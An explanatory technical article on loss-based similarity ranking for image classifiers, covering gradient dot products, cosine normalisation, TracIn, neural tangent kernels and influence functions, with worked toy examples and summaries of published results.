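# Ranking images by how a classifier's losses on them vary with its loss on a reference image

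## What is being compared: a reference image, candidate images and a loss

Loss-based similarity ranking is a way to inspect a trained image classifier. The user picks a reference image, and a program sorts a collection of candidate images by how closely the classifier's error on each one varies with its error on the reference. The user then looks at the highest-ranked candidates. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) shows its results in rows, with the reference on the left and the five highest-scoring candidates beside it. The classifier was Inception-v1, a 2014 neural network, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes.

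The ranking alone doesn't show that the pictures in rows like these influenced the classifier's answer on the reference image, or that the classifier uses whatever they share, such as a shaggy coat, even though the rows suggest both. Knowing exactly what the program compares helps explain why.

### A classifier, its loss and its loss gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, made of stacked layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

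Suppose a small classifier has three classes (cat, dog and truck), and its second-to-last layer turns a picture labeled "cat" into two activations, 2 and 1. The last layer works as follows.

| Class | Weights | Raw score | Probability | Residual | Gradient entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | −0.335 | (−0.670, −0.335) |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 | (0.489, 0.245) |
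| truck | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | (0.180, 0.090) |

The per-example loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label, here −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. The same picture would have a loss of 1.41 with the label "dog" and 2.41 with "truck", so the loss depends on both the picture and the label. The label can be written as a vector with a single 1, here (1, 0, 0), and the residual is the list of probabilities minus this vector.

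The loss gradient has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. In the last layer, an entry is the class's residual times the activation that the weight multiplies. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) derive this in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* for a model with only a last layer; in a deeper network, the entries for earlier layers come from the chain rule. The first entry in the table, −0.670, means that raising that weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0067. The toy last layer has six entries, and the largest network Hanawa and colleagues used had about 2.2 million.

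Training repeatedly moves the weights a small distance against the gradient. One such step, computed from the cat picture alone (a tenth of the gradient, last layer only), lowers that picture's loss from 0.41 to 0.33. The step also changes the losses on other pictures, because they run through the same weights. For example, it lowers the loss on a second picture, with activations 1.5 and 1 and also labelled "cat", from 0.68 to 0.58. If the second picture has the same pixels but is labelled "dog", the same step raises its loss from 1.18 to 1.31.

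All the scores in this family measure some version of that effect. A score is positive when lowering the loss on one image tends to lower the loss on the other, and negative when it tends to raise it. Papers on influence often use the opposite sign. Some scores compare the two loss gradients directly, usually by taking their dot product. Others are computed by perturbing the weights many times and correlating the resulting losses.

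### From a reference image to a ranked list

Hanawa and colleagues describe a general procedure that covers almost every method here. A relevance score is a function R(z, z′) of two labelled images, where z = (x, y) is an image with pixels x and label y. The user chooses a reference image and gives it a label. The program then computes R between the reference and each candidate and shows the candidates with the highest scores. In Hanawa and colleagues' definition, the candidates are the training images, and they select only the one with the highest score.

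The reference image can be given either the label the classifier predicts or its true label. Hanawa and colleagues use the predicted label because they want to explain a prediction, right or wrong. Adam and colleagues use ImageNet's validation images, which are already labeled. The two labels are the same when the classifier is right, but when it is wrong they can produce very different lists. If the toy picture really showed a dog, its residual would be (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) under the predicted label and (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) under the true one. These vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so the list for the predicted label would tend to contain images that support the mistake, while the list for the true label would tend to contain images that would help correct it.

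Many of the scores are also kernels. A kernel is a symmetric function whose similarity score for any two images equals the dot product of their feature vectors, the lists of numbers that represent them. The loss covariances of Adam and colleagues are kernels because each image's feature vector can be its loss on each perturbed copy of the model, minus its average loss (up to a constant factor). With a kernel, one can compute a table of scores for all pairs, which is 10,000 by 10,000 in their ImageNet experiment. Sorting a reference image's row gives its ranking.

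Some sensible scores are not kernels. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019) start with an asymmetric score, which measures how far the network's output on x′ moves when the weights are adjusted just enough to shift its output on x by a fixed small amount. Swapping x and x′ generally changes the score, because some inputs need a larger adjustment than others to shift their own output. They then derive symmetric versions, which behave as kernels.

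### Looking alike, responding alike, and causing

The word "similar" can refer to three relations between images. Two images may look alike to a person. The model may respond similarly to both, meaning that changes to its weights move both losses together. Or one image, by being in the training set, may have caused the model's behaviour on the other. Loss-based scores are computed from the model's responses. People confuse the three relations because the other two often accompany a high score, but for any two of them, one can hold without the other.

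A model can represent two images very differently even when they look alike. In an experiment on telling dogs from fish, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, altered training photographs so slightly that the pictures did not change at ordinary 8-bit colour precision. An altered photograph moved less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about the full average distance when measured in the final feature layer of the network (Inception v3). Retraining the network's top layer with a single altered photograph flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images. Koh and Liang searched for these alterations deliberately, so such pairs are presumably rare in an ordinary collection. When they do occur, the difference in features carries over to the loss gradients, because the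 gradient entries for the last layer are multiples of those feature activations.

A model can respond similarly to two images even if neither had any effect on it. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, examined CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 32-by-32-pixel images, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They found 39 and 104 duplicates respectively within the test sets, most of them the same photograph after a colour shift, a rescaling or a small translation. Suppose one image in such a pair is the reference and the other is a candidate. If the two were identical to the pixel and had the same label, their losses would be equal at every possible setting of the weights, so they would vary together perfectly. The losses on an image and a slightly shifted copy should vary together almost as closely. Yet neither image was used in training, so removing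 either would not change the classifier.

The same is true of every image shown from the ImageNet experiment, because all the candidates were validation images. Adam and colleagues distinguish "functional coupling", which their score measures, from "provenance", the question of which training points produced a behaviour. One limitation they list is that the method reveals correlation, not causation.

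When a test image has a near-duplicate in the training set, it is harder to tell why a classifier gets it right. Barz and Denzler found 286 such test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. ResNet-110's error rates on these images were 0% and 2.9% respectively, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counts about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set under a stricter rule (same object, same pose), and most classifiers got between 99% and 100% of them right. Barz and Denzler attribute their error rates to memorisation, which is plausible, but images that have near-duplicates may also be easier than average. The figures come from comparing some test images with others, without removing the training duplicates and retraining.

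A training image's influence is the change in the model's behaviour that would follow from deleting the image or changing its weight in the training loss. Koh and Liang estimate this without retraining by using an influence function, a formula based on gradients and the curvature of the training loss. They found that influential images need not resemble the test image. For one photograph of a clownfish, some of the most helpful training images were dogs. This is unlikely to be an artefact of the estimate, because they trained only the network's top layer, which amounted to logistic regression, and their formula had closely matched real retraining on a logistic regression for handwritten digits. They also tried a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on raw pixels. For the same photograph, a training image's influence fell steadily as its pixel distance from the photograph grew.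 So whether influential images look like the reference depends on the model.

The most influential images often do look like the reference image. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) shows a picture of a yellow flower, labelled "colt's foot", whose most helpful training images share its colours and floral structure. The paper's examples are selected, so they show only that resemblance and influence can go together. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite proposed a modified influence score in *RelatIF* (2020), partly because the plain score tends to return examples that look unrelated to the one being studied. For a classifier that guesses the language of a surname, the plain score matched the Russian name Vasyukov with Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, Russian names that the classifier had mistaken for Japanese. The modified score returned Gasyukov and Tsayukov.

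### Pixel neighbours, activation neighbours and losses

A loss-based score takes more computation than simpler ways of finding similar images, so it has to improve on them to be worth using. The simplest alternative is the distance between pixel values. Charpiat and colleagues point out that this distance can increase sharply after a shift or rotation that a person would barely notice, and that it carries no information about what kind of object an image shows. It also doesn't depend on the classifier, so the nearest neighbours would be the same for every model.

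A better measure is the distance between the two images' hidden activations at some layer of a trained network. Charpiat and colleagues object that choosing a layer, or a fixed rule for combining layers, is arbitrary. They also note that the network is typically a standard one chosen to imitate human perception, so it may not be the network under study.

Even with the right network, a layer's activations depend only on the weights up to that layer. In the toy example, the two pictures have activations (2, 1) and (1.5, 1), which are 0.5 apart. The training step changed all six last-layer weights but not this distance. Relabelling the second picture as a dog didn't change the distance either, but it made that picture's loss rise as the reference's loss fell, whereas before the two had fallen together. A score based on losses reflects both the weight change and the relabelling.

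Charpiat and colleagues make the role of the later weights precise. For a network with a single output and no shared weights, they show that the dot product of two output gradients equals

$$\sum_i \lambda_i(x, x')\, a_i(x)\, a_i(x')$$

where a_i(x) is the i-th activation on picture x, and λ_i grows with how strongly the neurons that use this activation affect the output on both pictures. An activation distance uses the same products but fixes λ in advance, layer by layer. Suppose some unit responds strongly to grass in two photographs but nothing downstream makes use of it. The unit still pulls the photographs together in activation space. In the gradient score its λ is zero.

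That formula uses gradients of the network's output, which require no label or loss. Charpiat and colleagues left the loss out deliberately, because a loss gradient depends on the training criterion as well as on the network. They were also working with noisy labels, since their application was aligning satellite photographs with badly drawn building maps. They argue that by the end of training on such data, the remaining error is mostly label noise, so the loss gradient points in more or less random directions. This is a good reason to avoid the loss when the labels are bad. It is a weaker reason when the question is why a classifier gave one particular label, since an output gradient alone doesn't specify which label is in question.

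Hanawa and colleagues compared all three kinds of score in 2020, on small networks. For each test image, they checked whether the top-ranked training image belonged to the predicted class. With a network of 12,000 weights on CIFAR-10, it did for 26% of test images using pixel distance, 75% using distance in the last hidden layer, and 99% using the cosine between loss gradients. The first two figures are a fair comparison, but the third is less impressive than it looks because the cosine is computed using both labels, and the test is whether those labels match.

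They also compared each ranking from a trained network with the ranking from a randomly initialised one. Pixel distance doesn't depend on the network, so its rank correlation is exactly 1. Distance in the last hidden layer gave 0.05 on CIFAR-10, so training had changed that ranking almost completely. But distance over all hidden layers gave 0.79 on handwritten digits, which suggests that an image's nearest neighbours by activation can depend much more on the images and the architecture than on what the network learned.

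Gradient scores came out near zero on this check, which is somewhat reassuring, but loss-based scores have their own weakness with untrained models. Adam and colleagues found that under some settings, random changes to the last layer's weights push the losses of all images with the same label up or down together, whatever the images show. After ten steps of perturbation on an untrained network, the loss correlations were enough to recover every image's label. A high score between two images with the same label may therefore reflect only the label.

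## The dot product of two loss gradients

The simplest gradient score is the dot product of two loss gradients. The calculation below starts with the effect of a single training step and separates the labels' contribution to the score from the images' contribution.

### One small step

Let w be the weights, z a candidate with its label, z′ the reference image with its label, and ℓ(w, z) the per-example loss. A training step of size η on the candidate alone moves the weights from w to w − η∇ℓ(w, z). If the step is small, the reference's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement of the weights:

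$$\ell(w - \eta\nabla\ell(w,z),\, z') - \ell(w, z') \approx -\eta\, \nabla\ell(w,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w,z')$$

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the step size η. Since η is the same for every candidate, sorting candidates by the dot product ranks them by how much one small step on each would lower the loss on the reference image.

A model with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose the reference's loss gradient is (2, 1) and there are three candidates.

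| Candidate | Loss gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | Approximate fall in the reference's loss after a step of size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.025 |
| B | (6, −2) | 12 − 2 = 10 | 0.10 |
| C | (0, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.02 |

B ranks first by a wide margin, mostly because its gradient is so long. A step on B moves the second weight the wrong way for the reference, but this subtracts only 2 from the 12 points gained on the first weight.

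The three-class classifier from earlier gives some idea of how accurate the formula is. The dot product of the two cat pictures' gradients is 1.03, so the formula predicts that a step of size 0.1 on the first picture will lower the second picture's loss by 0.103. The actual fall was 0.097. With the second picture relabelled "dog", the dot product is −1.29, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.129. The actual rise was 0.135.

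In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran the same check on a 240,000-weight network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For 100 random test images, they compared the predicted and actual change in loss at each training step and found a correlation of 0.978. Each step used a batch of images, so they tested the combined effect of a batch rather than the effect of one image on another.

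The dot product is the same whichever of the two images the step uses, but the effect of a real step differs slightly. In the toy classifier, a step on the second cat picture lowers the first one's loss by 0.093, while a step on the first lowers the second one's loss by 0.097. *D$^3$* (2026), which is about choosing the order of training data for language models, shows that in general the effects of two batches on each other are equal to first order and differ once the curvature of the loss matters. The difference is minor for small steps, so a symmetric score leaves out little.

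Before 2020, researchers were already using dot products of loss gradients as a substitute for influence functions that required less computation. An influence function also takes a dot product, but first multiplies one of the gradients by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If that multiplication only rescales every gradient by the same factor, the two scores produce the same ranking. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, tested this by comparing gradients before and after the multiplication on 1,000 MNIST training images. The ratio of their lengths was nearly constant, staying between 99 and 107. However, MNIST is an easy case, and the Hessian may affect the ranking more in a large network trained on photographs.

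### Stepping on the output instead of the loss

The asymmetric score of Charpiat and colleagues comes from the same thought experiment, with the network's output in place of the loss. Take a network with a single output f(x). To raise the output on x by a small amount ε, they change the weights by ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖², where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the output gradient. The output on another image x′ then changes by about ε times

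$$k(x, x') = \frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the outputs on x and x′ change by the same amount, and a value of 0 means that the output on x′ does not change. If x is the reference, the denominator is the same for every candidate, so ranking by the score gives the same order as ranking by the plain dot product of output gradients. If x is the candidate, the denominator varies between candidates, so the order can change.

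Charpiat and colleagues also prove that if two images have identical output gradients in a network without shared weights, then the network's outputs on them are equal, and so is every activation that can affect the output. The guarantee is weaker for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because they apply the same weights at every position. Their activations have to match only on average over the image, with each position weighted by its effect on the output. So two photographs can count as similar when the same texture appears in different corners, which seems right for a network built to ignore position.

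A classifier with K classes has K outputs, so the single number becomes a K-by-K matrix. The entry in row c and column c′ is the dot product of the gradient of output c on x with the gradient of output c′ on x′. Charpiat and colleagues suggest using the negative log probability of each class as the outputs. The negative log probability of class c is the loss that an image would have with the label c, so the entry is then the dot product of the loss gradient for x labelled c with the loss gradient for x′ labelled c′.

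Both approaches use the same matrix. A loss-based score takes the one entry determined by the two labels. Charpiat and colleagues instead normalise the matrix and average its diagonal, which gives every class the same weight and needs no labels. Most of that average concerns classes irrelevant to why the classifier called a particular picture a cat.

### The last layer: residuals times activations

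Since each entry of a last-layer gradient is a residual r_c times an activation a_i, the dot product of two such gradients adds up one product for every pair of class c and activation i, and the sum splits:

$$\sum_{c,i} (r_c\, a_i)(r'_c\, a'_i) = \Big(\sum_c r_c\, r'_c\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i\, a'_i\Big)$$

The last-layer score is thus the dot product of the residuals times the dot product of the activations. For the two cat pictures, the residuals have a dot product of 0.257 and the activations, (2, 1) and (1.5, 1), have a dot product of 4, so the score is 1.03, as before. Relabelling the second picture as a dog changes the first factor to −0.322 and leaves the second at 4. A bias, which is an adjustable constant added to each raw score, acts like a weight on an extra activation that always equals 1, so including one in the layer raises the second factor by 1.

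The split holds for any fully connected layer if the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs replaces the residual. Garima and colleagues use it to save time. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the direct calculation takes 2 million multiplications, while the two dot products take 3,000. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, extends the split to batches. The score between two batches is a weighted sum over all pairs of examples, where each pair contributes the product of an activation factor and a residual factor between −2 and 2.

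The activation factor usually can't be negative. Many image networks pass their activations through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the dot product of two lists without negative entries is zero or more. The sign of the last-layer score then depends only on the residuals. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) uses this to explain why loss gradients tend to align for images of the same class and oppose each other for images of opposite classes. It contrasts ResNets, which use ReLU, with vision transformers, which use GELU, a function that lets small negative values through.

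### How much of the score is the label

The residual factor depends on the labels and the predicted probabilities, and we can work out how far the labels alone determine it. Suppose the classifier gives an image's correct label probability 1 − δ and spreads the remaining δ evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The residual is then −δ for the correct label and δ/(K − 1) for every other class. A second image has its own error, δ′.

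If the labels are the same, the two residuals are multiples of each other and their dot product is

$$\delta\delta'\Big(1 + \frac{1}{K-1}\Big) = \delta\delta'\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

If the labels differ, two of the products are negative (one for each label) and the other K − 2 are small and positive:

$$\delta\delta'\Big(-\frac{2}{K-1} + \frac{K-2}{(K-1)^2}\Big) = -\delta\delta'\,\frac{K}{(K-1)^2}$$

Dividing by the lengths of the residuals gives a cosine of 1 when the labels match and −1/(K − 1) when they differ. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) derives the same result for two images with equal errors.

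| Number of classes | Residual cosine, same label | Residual cosine, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.001 |

With 1,000 classes, as on ImageNet, the residual factor leaves a candidate's activation score unchanged if the candidate has the reference's label. Any other candidate gets a score slightly below zero, however much it looks like the reference.

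Real classifiers don't spread their errors evenly. Suppose the model splits its probability between "cat" and "dog" for two pictures, one labelled "cat" and the other labelled "dog". Their residuals point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 whatever the number of classes. The lowest-ranked candidates should therefore come from the classes that the model confuses with the reference's class. This fits the result from Garima and colleagues, who found castles at the bottom of the list for a church. The cosine can also be positive for pictures with different labels. If the model puts all the probability missing from the correct label on "truck" for both a cat picture and a dog picture, the cosine is 0.5.

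Hanawa and colleagues note that the residual cosine is never negative for two images with the same label but can be for images with different labels. A slightly longer calculation gives a stronger result. If δ is the total probability the classifier gives to the wrong classes, and q is the vector of each wrong class's share of δ, then the entries of q add up to 1. The residual is δ times (q minus the label vector), and its length is δ√(1 + ‖q‖²), which is at most δ√2. Primes mark the second image's values. With the same label, the dot product is δδ′(1 + q·q′), which is at least δδ′, so the cosine is at least 1/2. With different labels, the dot product is at most δδ′(q·q′), and the cosine is at most 1/2.

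A ranking by residual cosine therefore puts every candidate with the reference's label level with or above every candidate with another label, whether or not the classifier is right and however its errors are distributed. All five images in a top row would share the reference's class even if the classifier had learned nothing about what that class looks like. The full score can break this ordering because it also depends on the activations and the sizes of the errors, but the residual cosine still favours candidates with the same label.

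Within a label, however, the residuals may carry very little information. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the classes of several datasets into two new ones, trained networks on the merged labels, and checked whether the top-ranked training image came from the same original class as the test image. The residual cosine alone did about as well as chance, because with two classes every residual is a multiple of (−1, 1) and the cosine can only be 1 or −1. It therefore can't distinguish a cat from a frog if both were merged into the same class. With many classes, the residuals can carry some information about the picture, because they include the probability the model gave to each wrong class. Any other information in a ranking about the pictures, beyond their labels, has to come from the activations and from the gradients in earlier layers.

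*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) notes that the residual factor falls towards zero quadratically as the model becomes sure of both images' labels. For two images with the same label, the factor is about 0.01 if the classifier gives each label a probability of 90%, and about 0.0001 at 99%. Most training images end up in this region, so the few that the model still gets wrong can outrank them by having a much larger factor.

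### Earlier layers and the tangent kernel

The chain rule extends the split to the whole network. Let J(x) be the matrix whose row c is the gradient of the raw score for class c with respect to all the weights. The loss gradient is the sum of these rows, each multiplied by the residual for its class. The dot product of two loss gradients is therefore

$$r(x)^\top\, \Theta(x, x')\; r(x'), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = J(x)\,J(x')^\top$$

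The K-by-K matrix Θ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its entries describe how a small step that changes one raw score on x would change each raw score on x′. It is called "empirical" because the gradients come from an actual network at its current weights, while the original tangent kernel is a theoretical object for infinitely wide networks.

If only the last layer counts, Θ is the dot product of the activations times the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the factorisation above. Each earlier layer adds its own matrix to Θ. These matrices can link different classes, since a step that raises the "dog" score on one picture may raise the "wolf" score on another. The labels therefore no longer fix the sign of the score, though they still strongly affect it. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* argues that the sign should follow the residuals when two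 images have similar matrices J. In its experiments, the pattern of same-class and cross-class pairs carried over from logistic regression to small networks, including a nine-layer ResNet.

Θ requires no labels, so one can ask how much of the classifier's behaviour it captures before introducing a loss. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild classifiers from such kernels. With 50,000 training images and 10 classes, the full kernel for all pairs has 500,000 rows and as many columns, so for each pair of images they kept only the sum of the diagonal of Θ. They divided it by a length for each of the two images so that identical inputs score 1, and called the result the trace neural tangent kernel.

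For a new image, the rebuilt model, or surrogate, computes the kernel similarity to every training image. For each class, it sums these similarities, weighted by learned coefficients, and puts the totals through a softmax. Engel and colleagues fitted the coefficients on the network's training data. They then compared the probabilities that the surrogate and the network gave to the correct class on test data, using Kendall's τ. This rank correlation is 1 when two models put all examples in the same order.

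Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. Without ties, a τ of 0.70 means that the two models put 85% of all pairs in the same order. The surrogates' test accuracy ranged from 0.03 percentage points above the original's to 2.2 points below it. Engel and colleagues also compared several kernels for two of the networks, the second of which, BERT, judges whether sentences are grammatical.

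| Kernel used for the surrogate | τ, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | τ, BERT on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trace tangent kernel | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| The same, without dividing by lengths | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Activations from several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Last-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The tangent kernel comes first in both columns, but on the image classifier it beats activations from several layers by only 0.01, measured on a single trained network. These results therefore give little reason to prefer gradients over activations, at least for reproducing an image classifier's outputs. Gradients also require much more computation. The trace kernel took 389 hours to compute for ResNet-18, although a version that first compresses the gradients with a random projection took 1.12 hours and reached a τ of 0.74.

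A good surrogate also doesn't show that the most similar images explain the prediction. Each training image has a learned coefficient for each class, so a very similar image can contribute less than a less similar one. When Engel and colleagues plotted how much each training image contributed, they found that many images each added a little and no small group ever dominated. They conclude that showing only the top images, without the rest of the distribution, may mislead people about how the model decides. This concern is relevant here because the method usually shows only five images.

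### TracIn: adding up the score over training

A dot product at the final weights describes a hypothetical next step, but the network reached those weights through many real steps. TracIn, which Garima and colleagues introduced, tries to account for those real steps. In its ideal form, it tracks the reference image's loss through training and attributes the fall in that loss at each step to the training image z used for the step. If every step uses a single image, the attributed amounts add up exactly to the total fall in the reference's loss over training.

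The ideal form is impractical, because one would have to choose the reference image before training and measure its loss at every step. Garima and colleagues therefore replace each fall in loss with the one-step approximation, and replace the full series of steps with k saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(w_i, z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_i, z')$$

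Here w_i is the i-th checkpoint and η_i is the learning rate (the training step size) leading up to it. Suppose a candidate's dot product with the reference was 20 at an early checkpoint, when the learning rate was 0.1, and 2.5 at the last one, when it was 0.01. Its score is 2 + 0.025 = 2.025, nearly all of it from the early checkpoint. Garima and colleagues call training images with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

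The checkpoint formula does not require z to be a training image. Garima and colleagues say that for an image outside the training set, the score approximates the influence the image would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint, even though it had no effect on the actual weights.

The choice of checkpoints matters. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint. Gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off, and Garima and colleagues warn that scores from the final weights alone could be noisy. This is a problem for anyone who has only those weights, as is common with published models. Weighting checkpoints by learning rate seems to matter less, since weighting them equally produced similar results on CIFAR-10.

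The main test of TracIn was a search for wrong labels. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-56 on the altered set, and sorted the training images by self-score, the score of an image with itself. The first 20% of the list contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for a third method, representer points. This was a good result in 2020, but because it tests only self-scores, it is weak evidence that the candidates ranked highest for some other image are the right ones.

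### Scores that change during training

In the same experiment, checkpoints differed in more than the size of their gradients. The top tenth of the list had a larger share of mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint, and more trucks at the 150th. Garima and colleagues think this is because the network learns different classes at different times.

Later work focuses on such changes. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) measured the effect of leaving out individual images at each epoch (one pass through the training data) for a network trained on MNIST. Some images mattered mostly at the beginning, some gained influence later, some stayed steady and some fluctuated widely. The measurements are relative to the other images in the same epoch, so an image can appear to gain influence when the others lose it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*,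 argue that networks learn in distinct stages, and that the influence of one example on another can rise, fall or change sign during training. If the sign changes, positive and negative terms in TracIn's sum partly cancel, so two images that strongly affected each other at different times could get a score near zero.

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, directly estimate how training on image i affects the loss on image j, instead of taking dot products. They simulate training steps on batches, record how the losses on individual images change, and compute the estimates from the slopes of those changes. The resulting graph has separate arrows from i to j and from j to i, so unlike the dot product it can represent an effect that is stronger in one direction. Tai and colleagues find that the graphs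 go through distinct phases during training. They also average the effects on each image, then average the results over all images. When some training labels are wrong, this overall average correlates strongly with test accuracy, so it can indicate how accurate a model is before anyone tests it. But a ranking for one reference image depends on individual arrows, which may be noisy even if an average over so many pairs is reliable.

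## Dividing by gradient length

In the two-weight example, candidate B outranked A because B's gradient was more than five times as long, even though A's gradient pointed in the same direction as the reference's. In a trained classifier, the images that the model fits badly usually have the longest gradients, so they can rank at the top for many references that are largely unrelated to them. The usual remedy is to divide by gradient length.

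### How a few images top many lists

The length of a last-layer gradient equals the length of the residual times the length of the activations. If the classifier gives the wrong classes a total probability of δ, the residual's length is between δ and 1.41δ. The residual is therefore at most 0.014 long for an image whose label gets a probability of 99%, and at least 0.99 long for one whose label gets 1%, perhaps because someone mislabelled it. If their activations are equally long, the badly fitted image's gradient is at least 70 times as long as the well-fitted one's. Gradients in earlier layers also depend on the residual, so they too tend to shrink as the fit improves.

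An image with such a long gradient needs hardly any alignment with the reference. Hanawa and colleagues give a condition under which candidate j is certain to outrank candidate i:

$$\|g_i\| < \|g_j\|\,\cos(g_{\text{ref}}, g_j)$$

Here g is a loss gradient. The condition works because candidate i's dot product with the reference cannot exceed the product of their lengths. For the reference (2, 1), B's side of the inequality is 6.32 × 0.71 = 4.47, so no candidate with a gradient shorter than 4.47 can beat B, whichever way it points.

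Hanawa and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. The gradient dot product picked almost only the very few training images with extremely long gradients, often regardless of the test image's class. Influence functions had the same problem, as did the Fisher kernel, a similar score that uses the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian.

Garima and colleagues dealt with it by hand, removing the training examples that the model misclassified before displaying TracIn's results on ImageNet and on a collection of Wikipedia abstracts. These examples were strong proponents or opponents for many different test examples. The tidy rows in their paper are therefore partly due to the filter as well as the score. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, found influence functions disappointing on photographs and blamed the same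 tendency, though they offer only a visual comparison.

### The gradient cosine

The gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients:

$$\cos(z, z') = \frac{\nabla\ell(w,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w,z')}{\|\nabla\ell(w,z)\|\;\|\nabla\ell(w,z')\|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The reference gradient's length is the same for every candidate, so only dividing by the candidate gradient's length can change the order.

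One can also divide by the square of the candidate gradient's length. Bacha and George, following Charpiat and colleagues, derive this version for losses before choosing the cosine. With (2, 1) as the reference gradient, each of the three scores ranks the candidates in a different order.

| Candidate | Gradient length | Dot product | Gradient cosine | Dot product divided by squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
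| A | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 6.32 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| C | 2.00 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Each score corresponds to a different hypothetical gradient step on the candidate. For the dot product, the step size is the same for every candidate, so a longer gradient moves the weights further. For the cosine, the weights move the same distance for every candidate. If that distance is 0.01, the reference's loss falls by about 0.022 for A, 0.016 for B and 0.010 for C. For the last column, each step lowers the candidate's own loss by the same amount. B ranks last there because a very small movement of the weights lowers its own loss by that amount, and such a small movement lowers the reference's loss only slightly.

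The right score depends on the question. Ordinary training uses the same step size for every image, so the dot product is closest to the effect of one more step. The cosine is better for finding images that move the weights in the same direction as the reference image does.

### What normalising discards

If A's gradient were a thousand times shorter, its cosine with the reference would still be 1.00, so A would top the list. But a step of size 0.01 on A would then lower the reference's loss by only 0.000025.

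The direction of such a short gradient may not mean much either. Suppose the candidate is a cat picture to which the classifier gives a 0.9999 probability of "cat", and the reference is another cat picture, for which all the probability not on "cat" is on "dog". The residual cosine is 1 if the candidate's remaining 0.0001 is also on "dog", but 0.5 if it is on "truck", so moving one ten-thousandth of the probability halves the last-layer score. Where that probability falls could reflect something real, such as a slightly dog-like face, but it could also be an accident of training.

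Rounding can make the problem worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, any probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1. The label's entry in the residual then becomes zero while the other entries stay nonzero, so the computed gradient can point in a very different direction from the true one. Since most training images end up with high label probabilities, this could affect a fair number of candidates in a heavily trained network.

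Normalising also doesn't stop the same candidates from ranking highly for many references. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on music-generating models, points out that a training example can score highly for many outputs either because its gradient is long or because that gradient lies close to the outputs' common direction. Normalising removes only the first cause. For example, two references with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1) have the common direction (1, 0), and a candidate whose gradient points that way has a cosine of 0.89 with both. In an image classifier, such candidates would presumably be typical members of a class, whereas the dot product favours odd ones. The typical images would look more sensible in a display but be just as unspecific to the reference.

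### Three tests from 2020

Hanawa and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far of the cosine with its alternatives, using three tests. A score passes the model randomisation test if it ranks the examples very differently for a trained model and a randomly initialised one. It passes the identical class test if its top-ranked training example belongs to the class the model predicts for the test example. The identical subclass test randomly merges the original classes into two, and a score passes if its top-ranked training example comes from the same original class as the test example. This last test uses only correctly classified examples.

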